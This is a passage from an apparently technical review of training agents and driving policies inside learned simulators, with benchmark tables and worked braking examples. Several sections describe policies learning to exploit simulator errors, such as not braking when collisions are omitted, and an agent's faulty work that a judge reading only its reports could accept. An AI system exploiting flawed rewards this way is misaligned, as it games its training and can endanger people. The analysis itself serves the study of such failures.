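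Wang and colleagues compared training in their environments with training in a simulator that had the same tasks and tools but used GPT-5 to write the tool responses. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes and tested them on three benchmarks not used in training: BFCLv3 for calling functions, τ²-bench, and MCP-Universe for using real online services. The table gives scores averaged over the three model sizes.

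| Training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 26.3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 simulator | 58.6 | 25.5 | 7.6 |
| Code, language-model judge only | 57.6 | 24.4 | 9.3 |
| Code, database checks only | 60.2 | 24.7 | 6.7 |
| Code, judge with database checks | 66.9 | 31.7 | 10.1 |

With both the judge and the database checks, agents trained in the code environments outperformed those trained in the simulator in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. Agents trained in the simulator did worse than the untrained model in four of the nine and better in another four.

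Wang and colleagues attribute the code environments' advantage over the simulator to more consistent responses, but their other results suggest that it came from the rewards. When a language model judged success in the code environments without looking at the database, agents trained there did better than simulator-trained agents in four comparisons, worse in four and equally well in one. Consistent responses alone therefore gave no clear advantage on these benchmarks.

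One of the paper's examples shows how the database improves the reward. After a tool error, an agent duplicated an event and added a session to the copy instead of the original. Each later call reported success, so a judge that read only the agent's actions and the responses might have accepted the result. The database showed that the original event hadn't changed. A language-model simulator has no such separate record to check.

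The comparison may also underrate simulators, because GPT-5 was not specifically trained to act as one. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 without examples predicted only 35% of ALFWorld's responses exactly, while the much smaller trained model predicted 99.9%. Part of that gap comes from differences in wording, but a trained simulator like DreamGym's might still have produced better agents.

### Adding noise on purpose

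Real software is also unreliable, and some developers deliberately add faults to training environments. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) argues that agents trained only on clean instructions and stable environments are poorly prepared for real use. It recommends starting with controlled, manageable noise and suggests simulating faults such as random network delays.

The Meituan LongCat Team used this approach to train a 560-billion-parameter model (*LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report*, 2026). The team built working environments from code and databases in more than 20 domains, and tested the code. It then added several kinds of fault and made them more complex as training continued. The team says that this substantially improved the model's robustness and performance in imperfect conditions. The model's score of 88.2% on τ²-bench reflects its whole training programme, so it doesn't isolate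 the effect of these faults.

Controlled noise can have the opposite effect on training from a simulator's own errors. Suppose a code environment makes each deletion fail 10% of the time but always shows the true contents of the basket. An agent that deletes the headphones and checks out immediately succeeds 90% of the time. Checking the basket first, and retrying once if the deletion failed, raises this to 99%. Because the reward depends on what the agent actually bought, training favours checking. Training in the flawed simulator favoured skipping the check because the check itself gave false information.

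Developers also choose how often controlled faults occur and can switch them off to measure their effect. If the faults occur at random and leave the reward correct, the agent can get more reward only by coping with them. A simulator's errors, by contrast, occur at unknown rates, often depend on what the agent does and can change the reward, so the agent may learn to exploit them.

Deliberate noise can still do harm if it is unrealistic. If deletions failed half the time in training but almost never in reality, the agent would waste steps checking whether they had worked. Similarly, the Doom agents trained at too high a temperature adapted to fireballs that swerved more than those in the actual game.

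## How simulator errors could become unsafe driving

A learned simulator that leaves out collisions could teach a driving policy that it doesn't need to brake. Driving simulators do make this error, often just before impact. Whether a policy trained in one would become dangerous depends on how the errors are distributed, how the policy trains and what checks it passes before it reaches a road.

### Four premises

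The argument appears in several recent papers, usually in a sentence or two. It has four premises.

1. Dangerous events are rare in the recordings. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, say that real driving data underrepresent rare but critical events.
2. Simulators are least accurate in those events. The same survey warns that they can produce implausible or inconsistent situations, and that small errors accumulate over long rollouts.
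3. Training rewards whatever the simulator permits. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *HanoiWorld*, point out that an agent can exploit a simulator's imperfections to produce rollouts that look good but don't correspond to reality.
4. On a road, one wrong action can kill. Tran and colleagues add that rare events dominate the risk in driving, so a small modelling error can cascade into a catastrophe.

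The main public collections of driving data contain almost no crashes, which supports the first premise. Researchers have measured the second directly. Experiments in Doom and with robot arms support the third, but the survey and *HanoiWorld* assume that it also holds for driving. Crashes clearly can kill, but Tran and colleagues do not measure how often a small modelling error leads to one.

Developers use simulators anyway because practice on real roads poses "prohibitive safety risks", according to *RAD* (2025), which trains a driving policy in scenes reconstructed from recordings.

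### When not braking looks cheaper

Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian who may step into the road. Braking always prevents a collision but carries a penalty of 1 for the delay and discomfort. A collision carries a penalty of 100. If the car doesn't brake, the true probability of a collision is 2%, so the average penalty for not braking is 2 and braking is the better choice.

If the simulator omits 60% of those collisions, the simulated collision probability falls from 2% to 0.8%. The expected penalty for not braking then appears to be only 0.8, so the policy learns not to brake. In 1,000 such encounters on a real road, it would have about 20 collisions instead of the 8 predicted in simulation.

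This kind of error changes only close decisions. If the simulator omits 60% of collisions in every situation, the policy wrongly drives on when the true probability of a collision is between 1% and 2.5%. It still brakes when a pedestrian has a 10% chance of stepping out. In the cases the policy gets wrong, the expected penalty for not braking is at most 2.5. Raising the penalty for a collision from 100 to 10,000 moves the wrong decisions to collision probabilities between 0.01% and 0.025%, but the limit stays at 2.5.

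The limit rises quickly as the simulator loses more collisions. If it loses 91% of them, the penalty for not braking can reach about 11. If it loses every collision of one kind, such as those with cyclists at night, the policy never learns to brake to avoid them, even when a collision is certain. Safety may therefore depend less on the average share of collisions lost than on whether the simulator always loses the same kinds.

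With the opposite error, the policy learns to brake needlessly. On a clear road where the true probability of a collision is 0.1%, the expected penalty for not braking is 0.1. If phantom obstacles cause collisions in another 2% of simulated rollouts, the expected penalty in the simulator rises to 2.1, so the policy learns to brake. Needless braking is usually less dangerous than failing to brake, but a driver close behind may not react in time.

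False collisions can also discourage braking. Suppose the simulator shows the pedestrian correctly, but in 1.5% of rollouts a simulated car behind fails to slow down and hits the braking car. The expected penalty for braking then appears to be 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, compared with 2 for driving on, so the policy drives on.

### Collisions that vanish

Recordings of ordinary driving contain few collisions. When a risky situation does occur, the driver usually resolves it, so the recording ends safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) calls this survivorship bias. A simulator trained on such recordings learns that risky situations end safely, much as a robot simulator trained on successful demonstrations learns that a closing gripper lifts the cup.

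The paper tests two simulators that generate driving video, Vista and GEM, on dashcam footage of 100 real crashes. Each simulator received a camera image from shortly before the impact and the path the car actually took, but no information about how other road users would move. The researchers then watched each generated video to see whether it showed a collision.

They also trained their own simulator on 7,700 clips of routine driving and 7,939 clips from accident recordings, 6,194 of which showed crashes. During training, they gave extra weight to the parts of the image that contain other road users, as Lu and colleagues had done for the ball in Pong. The table gives results in per cent.

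| Simulator | Collisions shown, 0.5 seconds before a real crash | False collisions in routine dashcam clips |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9 | 2 |
| GEM | 12 | 2 |
| Accident-trained simulator | 86 | 8 |

When their predictions started half a second before impact, Vista and GEM missed about 90% of the crashes. Uncertainty about the distant future can't explain this, because the danger is usually visible by that point. Both models did even worse when the predictions started earlier.

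The simulated car most often avoided the crash by leaving the path it was supposed to follow, for example by slowing down or stopping. This error is particularly bad for training because if the policy chooses to drive on and the simulator brakes instead, the policy gets credit for a safe outcome that its own action wouldn't have produced. In other videos, the two vehicles moved at matching speeds so that the gap never closed, or the scene froze. Together with the departures from the path, these failures accounted for nearly two-thirds of the scenes. In the rest of the missed crashes, the other road user changed course or vanished. In one scene where a van crossed in front of the car, Vista made the van disappear and GEM stopped the car.

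The comparison favours the accident-trained simulator because its training clips and the test scenes came from the same collection of dashcam videos. Vista and GEM may have done worse partly because the footage was unlike their training data. The test also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the accident videos and how much from the extra weight on road users.

Each simulator generated only one video per scene, so Vista's 9% could mean that it shows each crash about 9% of the time, or that it always shows 9 of the crashes and never shows the other 91. The second pattern would be much more dangerous in training, because a policy would have no incentive to avoid those 91 crashes, however long it trained.

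Training on accidents can also make a simulator show false collisions. The accident-trained simulator did so in 4 of 50 routine dashcam clips (8%), though with so few clips the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%. At 8%, not braking on a clear road would appear to carry an average penalty of 8 in the example above, and the policy would brake constantly. On 100 clips from nuScenes, a collection of routine city driving, no simulator exceeded 1%, but even a 1% rate would make driving on appear as bad as braking. Because routine driving is much more common than crashes, a small rate of false collisions can affect far more decisions than a large rate of missed ones.

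### Choosing an action with a flawed simulator

The same researchers tested whether a simulator's failure to predict collisions leads to bad decisions. A person drove a research van towards a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart, which crossed the van's path in six trials. For five moments before each crossing and five during it, the simulators predicted the results of driving on and of braking. A formula that rewarded safety, progress and comfort then scored the two predictions. The researchers counted a choice as correct if it matched what the driver had done.

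Before the dummy began to cross, Vista's predictions led to the correct choice, driving on, all 30 times. Once the dummy was crossing, they led to braking in only 30% of cases. In one of the cases where they did not, the dummy stayed at the same distance from the van although the van was supposedly moving towards it. The accident-trained simulator led to driving on in 90% of cases before the crossing and to braking every time during it. Its three errors all came at the last moment before the dummy moved, when braking was early but safe.

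Of the paper's tests, this one comes closest to the third premise. Both simulators used the same scoring formula, so the difference came from their predictions. With Vista, driving on towards the dummy scored higher in 70% of the decisions during the crossing. The researchers used recordings, so these decisions never controlled the van, and its driver braked each time. But the 60 decisions came from only six trials, and nobody trained a policy. Training would include many simulated crossings, and even a few that ended in a collision could teach the policy to brake if the collision penalty was high enough.

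The accident-trained simulator also led to better choices between driving policies on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths in recorded traffic. In 200 scenes where one of two policies succeeded and the other failed, choosing between them with Vista gave an average score of 63.7 out of 100. Choosing with the accident-trained simulator gave 78.3, and always choosing the better policy would have given 95.9.

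### Recordings without bad driving

Recordings of real driving also contain few examples of bad driving, which a policy in training often produces. In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) argue that simulators trained only on careful drivers hallucinate when given actions a careful driver wouldn't take. In one of their examples, the simulator Vista didn't follow a steering command that should have taken the car off the road. A policy practising in such a simulator would learn that steering off the road has no consequences.

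Yang and colleagues collected the missing examples in the driving simulator CARLA, where crashes harm nobody. A competent program drove for one second, then another program took over for four seconds and turned, forced a lane change, or disabled the brakes and accelerated into the car ahead. These drives and recordings of the competent program made up 88,000 clips, about half of them hazardous. The researchers trained their own simulator, ReSim, on these clips, 4 million clips from driving videos recorded around the world, and 85,000 clips from NAVSIM.

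The test of whether ReSim followed actions accurately used 540 recordings from Waymo's driving dataset, which was not part of ReSim's training data. Each simulator generated a video for each recorded path, and a separate network estimated from the video where the car had gone. The average difference from the intended path was 1.89 for Vista, 1.18 for a version of ReSim trained without the CARLA clips and 0.86 for the full version. Adding the CARLA clips, which show bad driving in a hand-built simulator, made the predictions more accurate even for good driving on real roads. The network's estimates were off by 0.58 even on the real videos, so part of the remaining 0.86 is measurement error.

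No real videos exist of what would have happened if these drivers had driven badly, so the researchers asked 15 people to compare videos of bad driving from three simulators. Each person answered 40 questions about which video was most realistic and which best followed the intended path. The full version of ReSim received the most votes on both. People can see whether a car swerves when it should, but they may not be able to judge whether it would really have hit something.

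ReSim's developers also used it to choose between two driving policies, Transfuser and LTF, in 300 difficult NAVSIM scenes where only one of the two succeeded. A network trained on CARLA's penalties for collisions and other mistakes scored each simulated video.

| Method of choosing | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always Transfuser | 47.7 |
| Always LTF | 47.2 |
| Vista's reward | 59.2 |
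| Average of the two policies | 66.8 |
| ReSim without CARLA clips | 69.7 |
| ReSim | 74.1 |
| Perfect choice | 94.2 |

Choosing with Vista was worse than averaging the two policies. But Vista bases its reward on its own uncertainty, so its low score reflects a different way of judging outcomes as well as any errors in its videos. The two versions of ReSim are a fairer comparison, and there the CARLA clips added 4.4 points. The full version was still 20 points below a perfect choice.

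ReSim still makes errors that would matter if a policy were trained inside it. It sometimes showed the car passing through a roadside barrier, and objects could change after being hidden behind other objects. Yang and colleagues leave training a policy in ReSim to future work. Speed is an obstacle, because ReSim takes two minutes on one processor to generate four seconds of video.

### Traffic that doesn't react

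Some driving simulators predict the positions of road users instead of camera images. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a standard test of these traffic simulators, lets the simulator control every road user, including the car that a policy would drive. But during training the policy would control that car, and the simulator would have to react to it. *Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether simulators can react to a car they don't control.

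The researchers simulated 4,393 recorded scenes twice, once with the simulator controlling every road user, and once with the policy's car repeating its recorded path while the simulator controlled the rest. The second simulation should be at least as realistic, because one of the cars moves exactly as it did in reality. The researchers counted a scene as confused if the realism score fell by more than 0.05 in the second simulation, either for the whole scene or for the other road users alone.

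| Traffic simulator | Realism score when controlling everyone | Confused scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7 |
| TrafficBots V1.5 with control dropout | 0.655 | 7.2 |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6 |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6 |

GUMP scored higher than TrafficBots on realism but was confused about twice as often, so the standard realism score is a poor guide to whether a simulator is suitable for training. Schofield and colleagues attribute the difference to how the simulators learned. TrafficBots and GUMP trained on rollouts in which they controlled every road user, and may have learned to coordinate everyone's movements. SMART trained on recorded histories, so it had already encountered road users it didn't control.

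In one scene, the policy's car stopped at a yellow light, as it had in the recording, and the simulated car behind drove into it. Schofield and colleagues warn that such an error "incentivizes not stopping at intersections", for the same reason that the phantom collision from behind made braking look harmful. They also think a policy penalised for the simulator's mistakes might avoid other traffic or drive too cautiously. They didn't train a policy to find out which of these would happen.

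The standard test leaves out some of the road users that influence the policy's car. Adding them raised TrafficBots' share of confused scenes from 16.7% to 24.8%. The errors were therefore more common among the road users that matter most to the policy.

The proposed remedy, control dropout, gives each road user a 10% chance during the simulator's training of following its recorded path instead of the simulator's prediction, so the simulator is trained to react to movements it didn't generate. This more than halved the share of confused scenes for TrafficBots and barely changed its realism score.

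The confusion rate is an imperfect measure of danger because a drop in realism can come from an odd change of speed as well as from a crash. The tests also used only paths that human drivers had taken. A half-trained policy would behave more strangely and might confuse the simulators more often.

### What a guarantee would require

A policy that makes 10 decisions a second makes 300 in 30 seconds. The safe-horizon formula from *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives the accuracy that would rule out large reversals over that time. With a tolerance of ε = 1, it requires 300 = 1 + 1/√δ, so

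δ = 1/299² ≈ 0.00001.

For every situation and action, the simulator could misplace at most about 1 part in 89,000 of the probability of what happens next. Checking this would be impractical. If a simulator never shows a pedestrian stepping out in a particular situation, developers would need about 270,000 recorded steps of that situation, with nobody stepping out, to establish with 95% confidence that real pedestrians do so less than once in 89,000 steps.

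In the braking example, costs range from 0 to 100 per step, so setting ε to 1 would still allow reversals as large as the cost of a whole collision. Reducing the tolerance to one point, the cost of braking once, would require an ε of 0.01. The simulator's error would then have to be below about 1 in 9 million.

Current simulators fall far short of this in dangerous situations. If the crashes in the dashcam test were already unavoidable half a second (five decisions) before they happened, a simulator that shows them only 9% of the time must have an error of at least 0.38 at one or more of those five steps. The formula then gives a safe horizon of less than three steps.

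The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, so a simulator far less accurate than it requires could still produce a policy that drives carefully. This could happen if the simulator's errors don't affect the choice of action, or if the training method prevents the policy from exploiting them. The calculation shows only that developers can't rely on this formula to prove that a driving simulator is safe to train in.

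### Real recordings have the same gap

Defenders of simulated training can reply that the shortage of crashes also affects policies that imitate recorded drivers, since they learn from the same recordings. The survey by Xu and colleagues lists blind spots for rare events as a main weakness of imitation. Simulated practice might produce a safer driver than imitation alone, even if the simulator simulates many crashes incorrectly.

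A shortage of collision data affects both imitation learning and reinforcement learning in a learned simulator, but in different ways. Recorded drivers brake when a pedestrian approaches the kerb, and a policy that imitates them brakes too, although it has never seen the collision that braking prevents. Reinforcement learning in a simulator that never produces collisions can remove that habit, because braking appears to have drawbacks and no benefit. A penalty for departing from the imitated behaviour, such as the one used in Dreamer 4, should make this less likely, though it would also make it harder for the policy to learn better responses than the recorded drivers'.

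### Generating dangerous events on demand

Learned simulators can also produce rare events deliberately, which is why Xu and colleagues consider them well suited to the problem. *CounterScene* (2026) describes a method that finds the road user whose caution keeps a scene safe and removes that caution, leaving everyone else to behave normally. Eight to ten seconds into the simulation, 22.7% of its scenes had a collision, compared with 12.3% for an earlier method, CCDiff, and its simulated paths were closer to the real ones. CrashSim, the system in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), reproduced the mix of crash types in real statistics more closely than the methods it was compared with.

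These results show that the shortage of dangerous events can be partly fixed. But both systems create scenes for testing, and neither result shows that training on those scenes makes a policy safer. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* adds that most such generators produce paths instead of camera images, so they can't supply crash images for training a video simulator.

Collisions can also be more frequent in training than in real driving. If a fifth of the training scenes end in a collision, a policy trained on them without adjustment will brake far too often. Developers can correct for this by weighting each scene to match its real-world frequency, but they need a reliable estimate of that frequency.

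Developers might instead replay a recorded near miss with a different action. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, found that the replay can omit the event that made the scene dangerous. Suppose a car emerged from a side street two seconds into a recording. A developer gives the simulator only the first second and asks what would have happened if the policy's car had accelerated. Nothing in that second indicates that another car is coming, so the simulator may produce a believable video of an empty junction.

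This isn't necessarily an error in ordinary training, where cars need to emerge about as often as they do in reality but no particular car has to appear. But it defeats the purpose of replaying a near miss, because the danger disappears from the replay. Zhang and colleagues were often able to restore the event by shifting the later recorded frames to the new camera position and using the simulator to fill in only what those frames don't show. They tested this in CARLA, where they could rerun the same scene with a different action, and only over periods too short for other drivers to react.

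### Cautious training, tests and filters

The third premise is weaker if training puts extra weight on bad outcomes. Xu and colleagues describe methods that optimise the average of the worst outcomes instead of all outcomes. In the braking example, suppose training uses only the worst 1% of rollouts. Without braking, 0.8% of all rollouts in the flawed simulator end in a collision, so the average penalty across the worst 1% is 80. The penalty for braking is 1, so the policy brakes even though the simulator misses some collisions.

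This works only if the simulator still produces some collisions. It also makes phantom obstacles more harmful. If they cause a collision in just 0.1% of rollouts on a clear road, the average penalty over the worst 1% is 10, and the policy brakes unnecessarily.

Developers also test a trained policy before it drives on the road, and they can add what Xu and colleagues call a shield, which overrides unsafe actions while the car is driving. A simple shield might calculate the car's stopping distance and brake before the gap to an obstacle becomes that short. For a car travelling at 10 metres a second that can slow by 5 metres a second every second, the stopping distance is 10 metres. The shield would brake even if the policy had learned never to, as long as the car's sensors had detected the obstacle.

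Such checks help most when they don't depend on the simulator that trained the policy. Testing in the same simulator would show 8 collisions in 1,000 encounters when the real number was 20. A filter that used Vista's predictions would often have let the van continue towards the dummy. To rule out a 2% collision rate with 95% confidence, an independent test needs about 150 dangerous encounters without a collision. Waiting for that many on public roads would be slow and dangerous, but developers can stage them on a closed track with a dummy.

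## Driving policies trained in learned simulators

Developers report that driving policies crash less and complete more routes after practising in learned simulators. Most of these results come from tests in simulation, and one prominent result appears to come from testing the policy in the same simulator that trained it. The road evidence consists of 180 low-speed trials with a small automated vehicle and favourable impressions from one carmaker's test drivers. No result shows that a simulator error taught a policy an unsafe habit, but few of the tests could have detected such a habit.

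### A policy tested in the simulator that trained it

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, reports that a driving policy had fewer collisions after training in a learned simulator. The simulator generates video for up to seven cameras around the car. Training runs in a closed loop, so the policy's actions affect the video it receives next.

1. The policy looks at the camera images and plans a path.
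2. A controller and a simple model of the car's motion work out where that path takes the car.
3. The simulator generates the next images from the car's new position, a detailed map, and the positions of obstacles and other road users.
4. A formula calculates the reward from the same positions. The car earns reward for making progress and staying on the road. It loses reward for collisions, leaving the road, uncomfortable driving and coming within three seconds of a collision.
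5. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, adjusts the policy.

Xiaomi's team compared the trained policy with two existing ones in 1,000 scenes from NAVSIM, the benchmark built on recorded traffic.

| Policy | Collision rate (%) | Scenarios completed (%) | Minimum time to collision (seconds) | Progress (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 1.4 | 80.3 | 0.504 | 81.0 |
| ST-JEPA | 1.2 | 95.2 | 0.614 | 84.7 |
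| Trained in the simulator | 0.4 | 96.3 | 0.740 | 84.5 |

If each scene counts once, these rates correspond to 14, 12 and 4 collisions. If two equally safe policies had 16 collisions in total, in unrelated scenes, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur about one time in 13. The evidence would be stronger if the trained policy had avoided collisions in the same scenes where ST-JEPA crashed, but the team doesn't report how much the two policies' collision scenes overlap. The team also added new action-selection components to an existing design, and doesn't report how the modified policy drove before it trained in the simulator.

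### Errors that training and testing share

Xiaomi's team tested the policy on new scenes, built from NAVSIM's test recordings rather than the training and validation recordings used for the training scenes. But the team's illustrations of the tests show images from the same simulator. New scenes can show whether a policy has merely memorised its training scenes, though they can't reveal a mistake that the simulator makes in every scene.

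Suppose a policy would cause 22 collisions in 1,000 real scenes, and the simulator shows 12 of them but never the other 10. In training, the policy learns to avoid 8 of those 12. It also learns to drive faster wherever the simulator never shows a crash, which doubles the missed collisions to 20. In a test in the same simulator, collisions would fall from 12 to 4, but in the real scenes they would rise from 22 to 24.

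Xiaomi's design prevents the most obvious version of this problem. The reward formula uses positions instead of images, so a car that vanishes from the generated video still counts as an obstacle, and driving through it still lowers the reward.

Other errors could still affect both training and testing. The simple model of the car's motion may mispredict how the car moves in an emergency swerve. The generated images may show a pedestrian at night more clearly than a real camera would.

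Other road users may also move unrealistically, as may have happened in one of Xiaomi's examples. ST-JEPA waits behind a vehicle stopped in its lane and is hit from behind by another car, while the trained policy steers around the stopped vehicle. Xiaomi's team counts the collision as a failure of ST-JEPA. But if the car behind was repeating a recorded path and couldn't brake, the simulator was at fault. Schofield and colleagues found such rear-end collisions in traffic simulators and warned that they penalise stopping. A policy that met many of them in training might learn to overtake when it should wait.

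To train its simulator, Xiaomi's team collected about 78,000 examples of crashes and other rare events from hand-built simulators, video generators and public footage, roughly 0.6% of all training samples. The last stage of training, which makes the simulator fast enough for closed-loop use, left these examples out. The team warns that this stage's methods can sharply reduce the variety of what a simulator generates, and it chose the stage's data to counter this. The team's sample video of a realistic rear-end collision comes from an earlier stage, so it doesn't show how well the finished simulator depicts crashes.

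Xiaomi also tested six versions of a driving policy in both its simulator and real cars, and they ranked in the same order in both. The correlation was −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking. The minus signs presumably mean that a higher number is better on one scale and worse on the other. This is useful evidence that the simulator can be used to compare policies, though with only six versions the true correlations could be much weaker.

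The agreement may not extend to a policy trained in the simulator, because training gives the policy a chance to exploit the simulator's errors. Xiaomi's team doesn't say whether any of the six versions were trained in the simulator, and its results for the policy that was trained there don't include a road test.

### Consistency and driving scores in CARLA

In *Crisp-Drive*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the final test of their policy on 220 routes in CARLA, a hand-built driving simulator. Their learned simulator had learned from recordings made in CARLA, so CARLA stands in for the real environment, and a policy that relied on the learned simulator's errors should do badly there.

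The policy first trained in the frozen learned simulator for 100,000 episodes, with three-second rollouts. It then trained in CARLA with GRPO, the algorithm used in several of the robot studies. Its driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for mistakes, was 84.1, and it succeeded on 63.2% of routes. The best competing policy based on a learned simulator, EponaV2, scored 79.4 and succeeded on 52.7%. Transfuser++, which imitates recorded driving and also uses a laser sensor, scored 80.9 and succeeded on 62.6%. The policy's 0.6-point lead over Transfuser++ in success rate could be due to chance.

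Han and colleagues tried to keep their simulator's predictions from drifting over a rollout by combining each new prediction with information from the previous five. A learned gate sets how much weight each gets. They compared this method with simpler ways of using the same history. Image error in the table is the statistical difference between generated and real images over a ten-second rollout.

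| Use of recent history | Driving score | Routes succeeded (%) | Image error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 49.2 | 81.5 |
| Simple average | 74.4 | 53.2 | 78.6 |
| Recurrent network | 77.8 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Attention without a gate | 81.1 | 60.0 | 72.3 |
| Attention with a gate | 84.1 | 63.2 | 69.4 |

Driving improved with each reduction in image error. This is the most direct evidence from driving that a more consistent simulator trains a better policy, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the simulator's network also processes the camera images while the policy drives. A network that uses recent history gives the policy a steadier view of traffic during the test as well as better training, and the experiment doesn't separate these benefits.

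The practice in CARLA complicates the result further, because the policy is also tested in CARLA. In a version without that practice, adding consistency raised the driving score from 65.2 to 73.1 and the success rate from 45.3% to 52.5%. This 7.9-point gain in driving score is probably a better estimate of the effect than the 14-point gain in the table. The table's first row is also hard to reconcile with the score of 78.6 that the basic system reached when only the practice in CARLA was added. The version without history appears to have had the same practice plus another improvement to the simulator, yet it scored 70.1. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

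The other improvement trained the simulator to separate the road users who matter to the car from those who don't, using labels based on distance and time to collision. On its own, it raised the driving score from 65.2 to 75.4, slightly more than consistency did. But it reduced the image error only from 90.5 to 86.3, while consistency reduced it to 78.2. When random labels replaced the original ones, the full system's driving score fell from 84.1 to 67.5. As the work on objective mismatch would predict, accuracy about the road users who matter to the car was more important for driving than realistic images.

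Han and colleagues also varied the length of the simulated rollouts.

| Simulated steps | Seconds simulated | Driving score | Routes succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 77.1 | 60.2 |
| 6 | 3 | 84.1 | 63.2 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 88.4 | 66.3 |
| 12 | 6 | 86.2 | 65.6 |

Scores rose with rollout length up to nine steps, then fell slightly. Han and colleagues chose six steps as their standard setting, partly because nine took about twice as much computing time. Medium-length rollouts also worked best in most of the Atari games that Holland and colleagues tested with a simulator trained in advance.

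### Scores based on recorded driving

Recordings of real drives offer another test that doesn't share the simulator's errors. In *DreamerAD* (2026), a policy trained on a simulator's compressed predictions scored 87.7 on the second version of NAVSIM, a score the paper describes as the best at the time. Many video simulators refine each frame in many steps, which can take two seconds. DreamerAD cuts the steps from 100 to 1, which makes it 80 times faster and lets a policy practise far more often.

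DreamerAD's reward comes from a network that takes the simulator's compressed states as input. If a state leaves out a car, the network may reward the policy for driving on as if the road were empty. Xiaomi's formula avoids this because it receives the positions of other cars separately. DreamerAD restricts the policy to physically plausible paths, which rules out some kinds of exploitation, but a plausible path can still run into a car that the simulator left out.

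In *Residual-Guided Lightweight Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Aware Trajectory Selection*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave the policy even less freedom. It chooses from a fixed set of candidate paths with the help of a frozen simulator, then makes small adjustments. Adding reinforcement learning to the system reduced the average distance from the recorded drivers' paths by 3.99%. The policy kept an advantage even when the researchers removed or shuffled its information about risk, so its gain doesn't seem to depend on predicting danger correctly.

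Distance from a recorded path is also a weak measure of safety. A policy can stay within half a metre of the path and still hit a cyclist, or score poorly because it safely passed an obstacle on the opposite side from the recorded path. The review *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) argues that such measurements should not replace closed-loop tests. It recommends reporting collisions, rule violations and human interventions, with separate results for rare events, because average city driving is a weak test.

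### Limiting practice in generated scenes

Some developers reduce the risk of hallucination by keeping generated images out of reinforcement learning. In *DriveZero* (2026), a teacher policy trains in traffic scenes built from nuPlan, a collection of real driving logs, and receives compact descriptions of the scene instead of camera images. A second policy, which receives only camera images, then learns from the teacher's driving instead of human driving.

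This arrangement uses no generated images, so flaws in them can't mislead the teacher. But other road users' responses to the teacher must still be simulated, because a log shows only how they responded to the original driver. If simulated drivers always make room for a car that cuts in, the teacher will learn to cut in, and the camera policy will copy it.

In Xiaomi's comparison of results on the first version of NAVSIM, DriveZero scored 94.8 out of 100. Xiaomi's own planner, which learned from recordings, scored 94.9, or 95.3 when it also received the simulator's internal representation of the scene. With that input, the planner could use what the simulator had learned about traffic without being trained in its rollouts. The extra information helped the car stay on the road and make progress, but it didn't change the score for avoiding at-fault collisions, and the time-to-collision score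 fell slightly.

*Dreamer-SAC* (2026) trains a policy on a mix of real experience and short simulated rollouts that start from real states. The policy outperformed DreamerV3, SAC and PPO in MetaDrive, a hand-built driving simulator, and further tests confirmed that the real experience was important. This "real" experience came from MetaDrive, whereas the developer of a road vehicle would have to collect it in traffic or on a test track.

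### Trials with a small automated vehicle

Han and colleagues also ran their policy on a low-speed automated vehicle with six cameras. The vehicle had to deal with oncoming vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians, avoid fixed obstacles, and make left and right turns. The researchers tested each of three driving styles 20 times on each kind of task.

| Driving style | Successes in 60 trials | Collisions |
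|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 56 | 1 |
| Moderate | 57 | 1 |
| Aggressive | 53 | 5 |

The policy succeeded in 92% of the trials, so much of what it had learned in simulation carried over to a physical vehicle. Four of the seven collisions happened in the 60 trials with oncoming vehicles or pedestrians, a collision rate of nearly 7% where collisions would matter most.

It isn't clear whether simulator errors caused these collisions. The styles differ in how the reward weighs collisions and lane departures against progress, so the aggressive style may have collided more because of its reward. The policy had also trained in both the learned simulator and CARLA, and it could have learned something false from either. To isolate the learned simulator's effect, the researchers would have had to run the same trials with a policy that hadn't trained in it.

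### XPeng's road tests

The Chinese carmaker XPeng already uses a learned simulator, X-World, to develop the software for its customers' cars. In April 2026, the company announced that X-World was part of its production work on closed-loop simulation and online reinforcement learning, and that it had used X-World extensively while releasing its driving model, VLA 2.0, to customers (XPENG, 2026). The announcement gives no evidence that training in X-World made the cars safer.

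XPeng's report on a newer version, *X-World 1.6* (2026), has one sentence on the results of policy training. It says that internal road testers noticed "qualitative improvements" in the policy's behaviour. The team states that it is not publishing quantitative road-test results or details of its training system.

Test drivers can notice smoother braking or fewer hesitations within a few days, but dangerous mistakes may be too rare for them to see. Suppose a policy makes one serious mistake every 100,000 kilometres. A tester who covers 10,000 kilometres has only about a 10% chance of encountering one. If simulated practice doubled that rate, the chance would rise to 18%, but most testers would still see no serious mistakes and could truthfully report that the car drives better, even though it had become more dangerous.

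Most of the report's results are given relative to version 1.0 of the simulator. In one test, XPeng's team gave a driving policy both a real video and a simulated version of it, then measured how far apart the two planned paths ended. The average distance was 20.9% lower with the new simulator than with version 1.0. The team doesn't give the distances, so the improvement could be from ten metres to about eight or from one metre to about 80 centimetres. The test resembles the behaviour-consistency score that Huang and colleagues used for simulated web pages.

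In another test, reviewers judged how well each version of the simulator reproduced known failures of a driving policy. The new version was better in 19% of cases, similar in 77.4% and worse in 3.6%. "Similar" can mean that both versions reproduced the failure or that neither did, so these figures don't measure how often the simulator reproduces a failure accurately.

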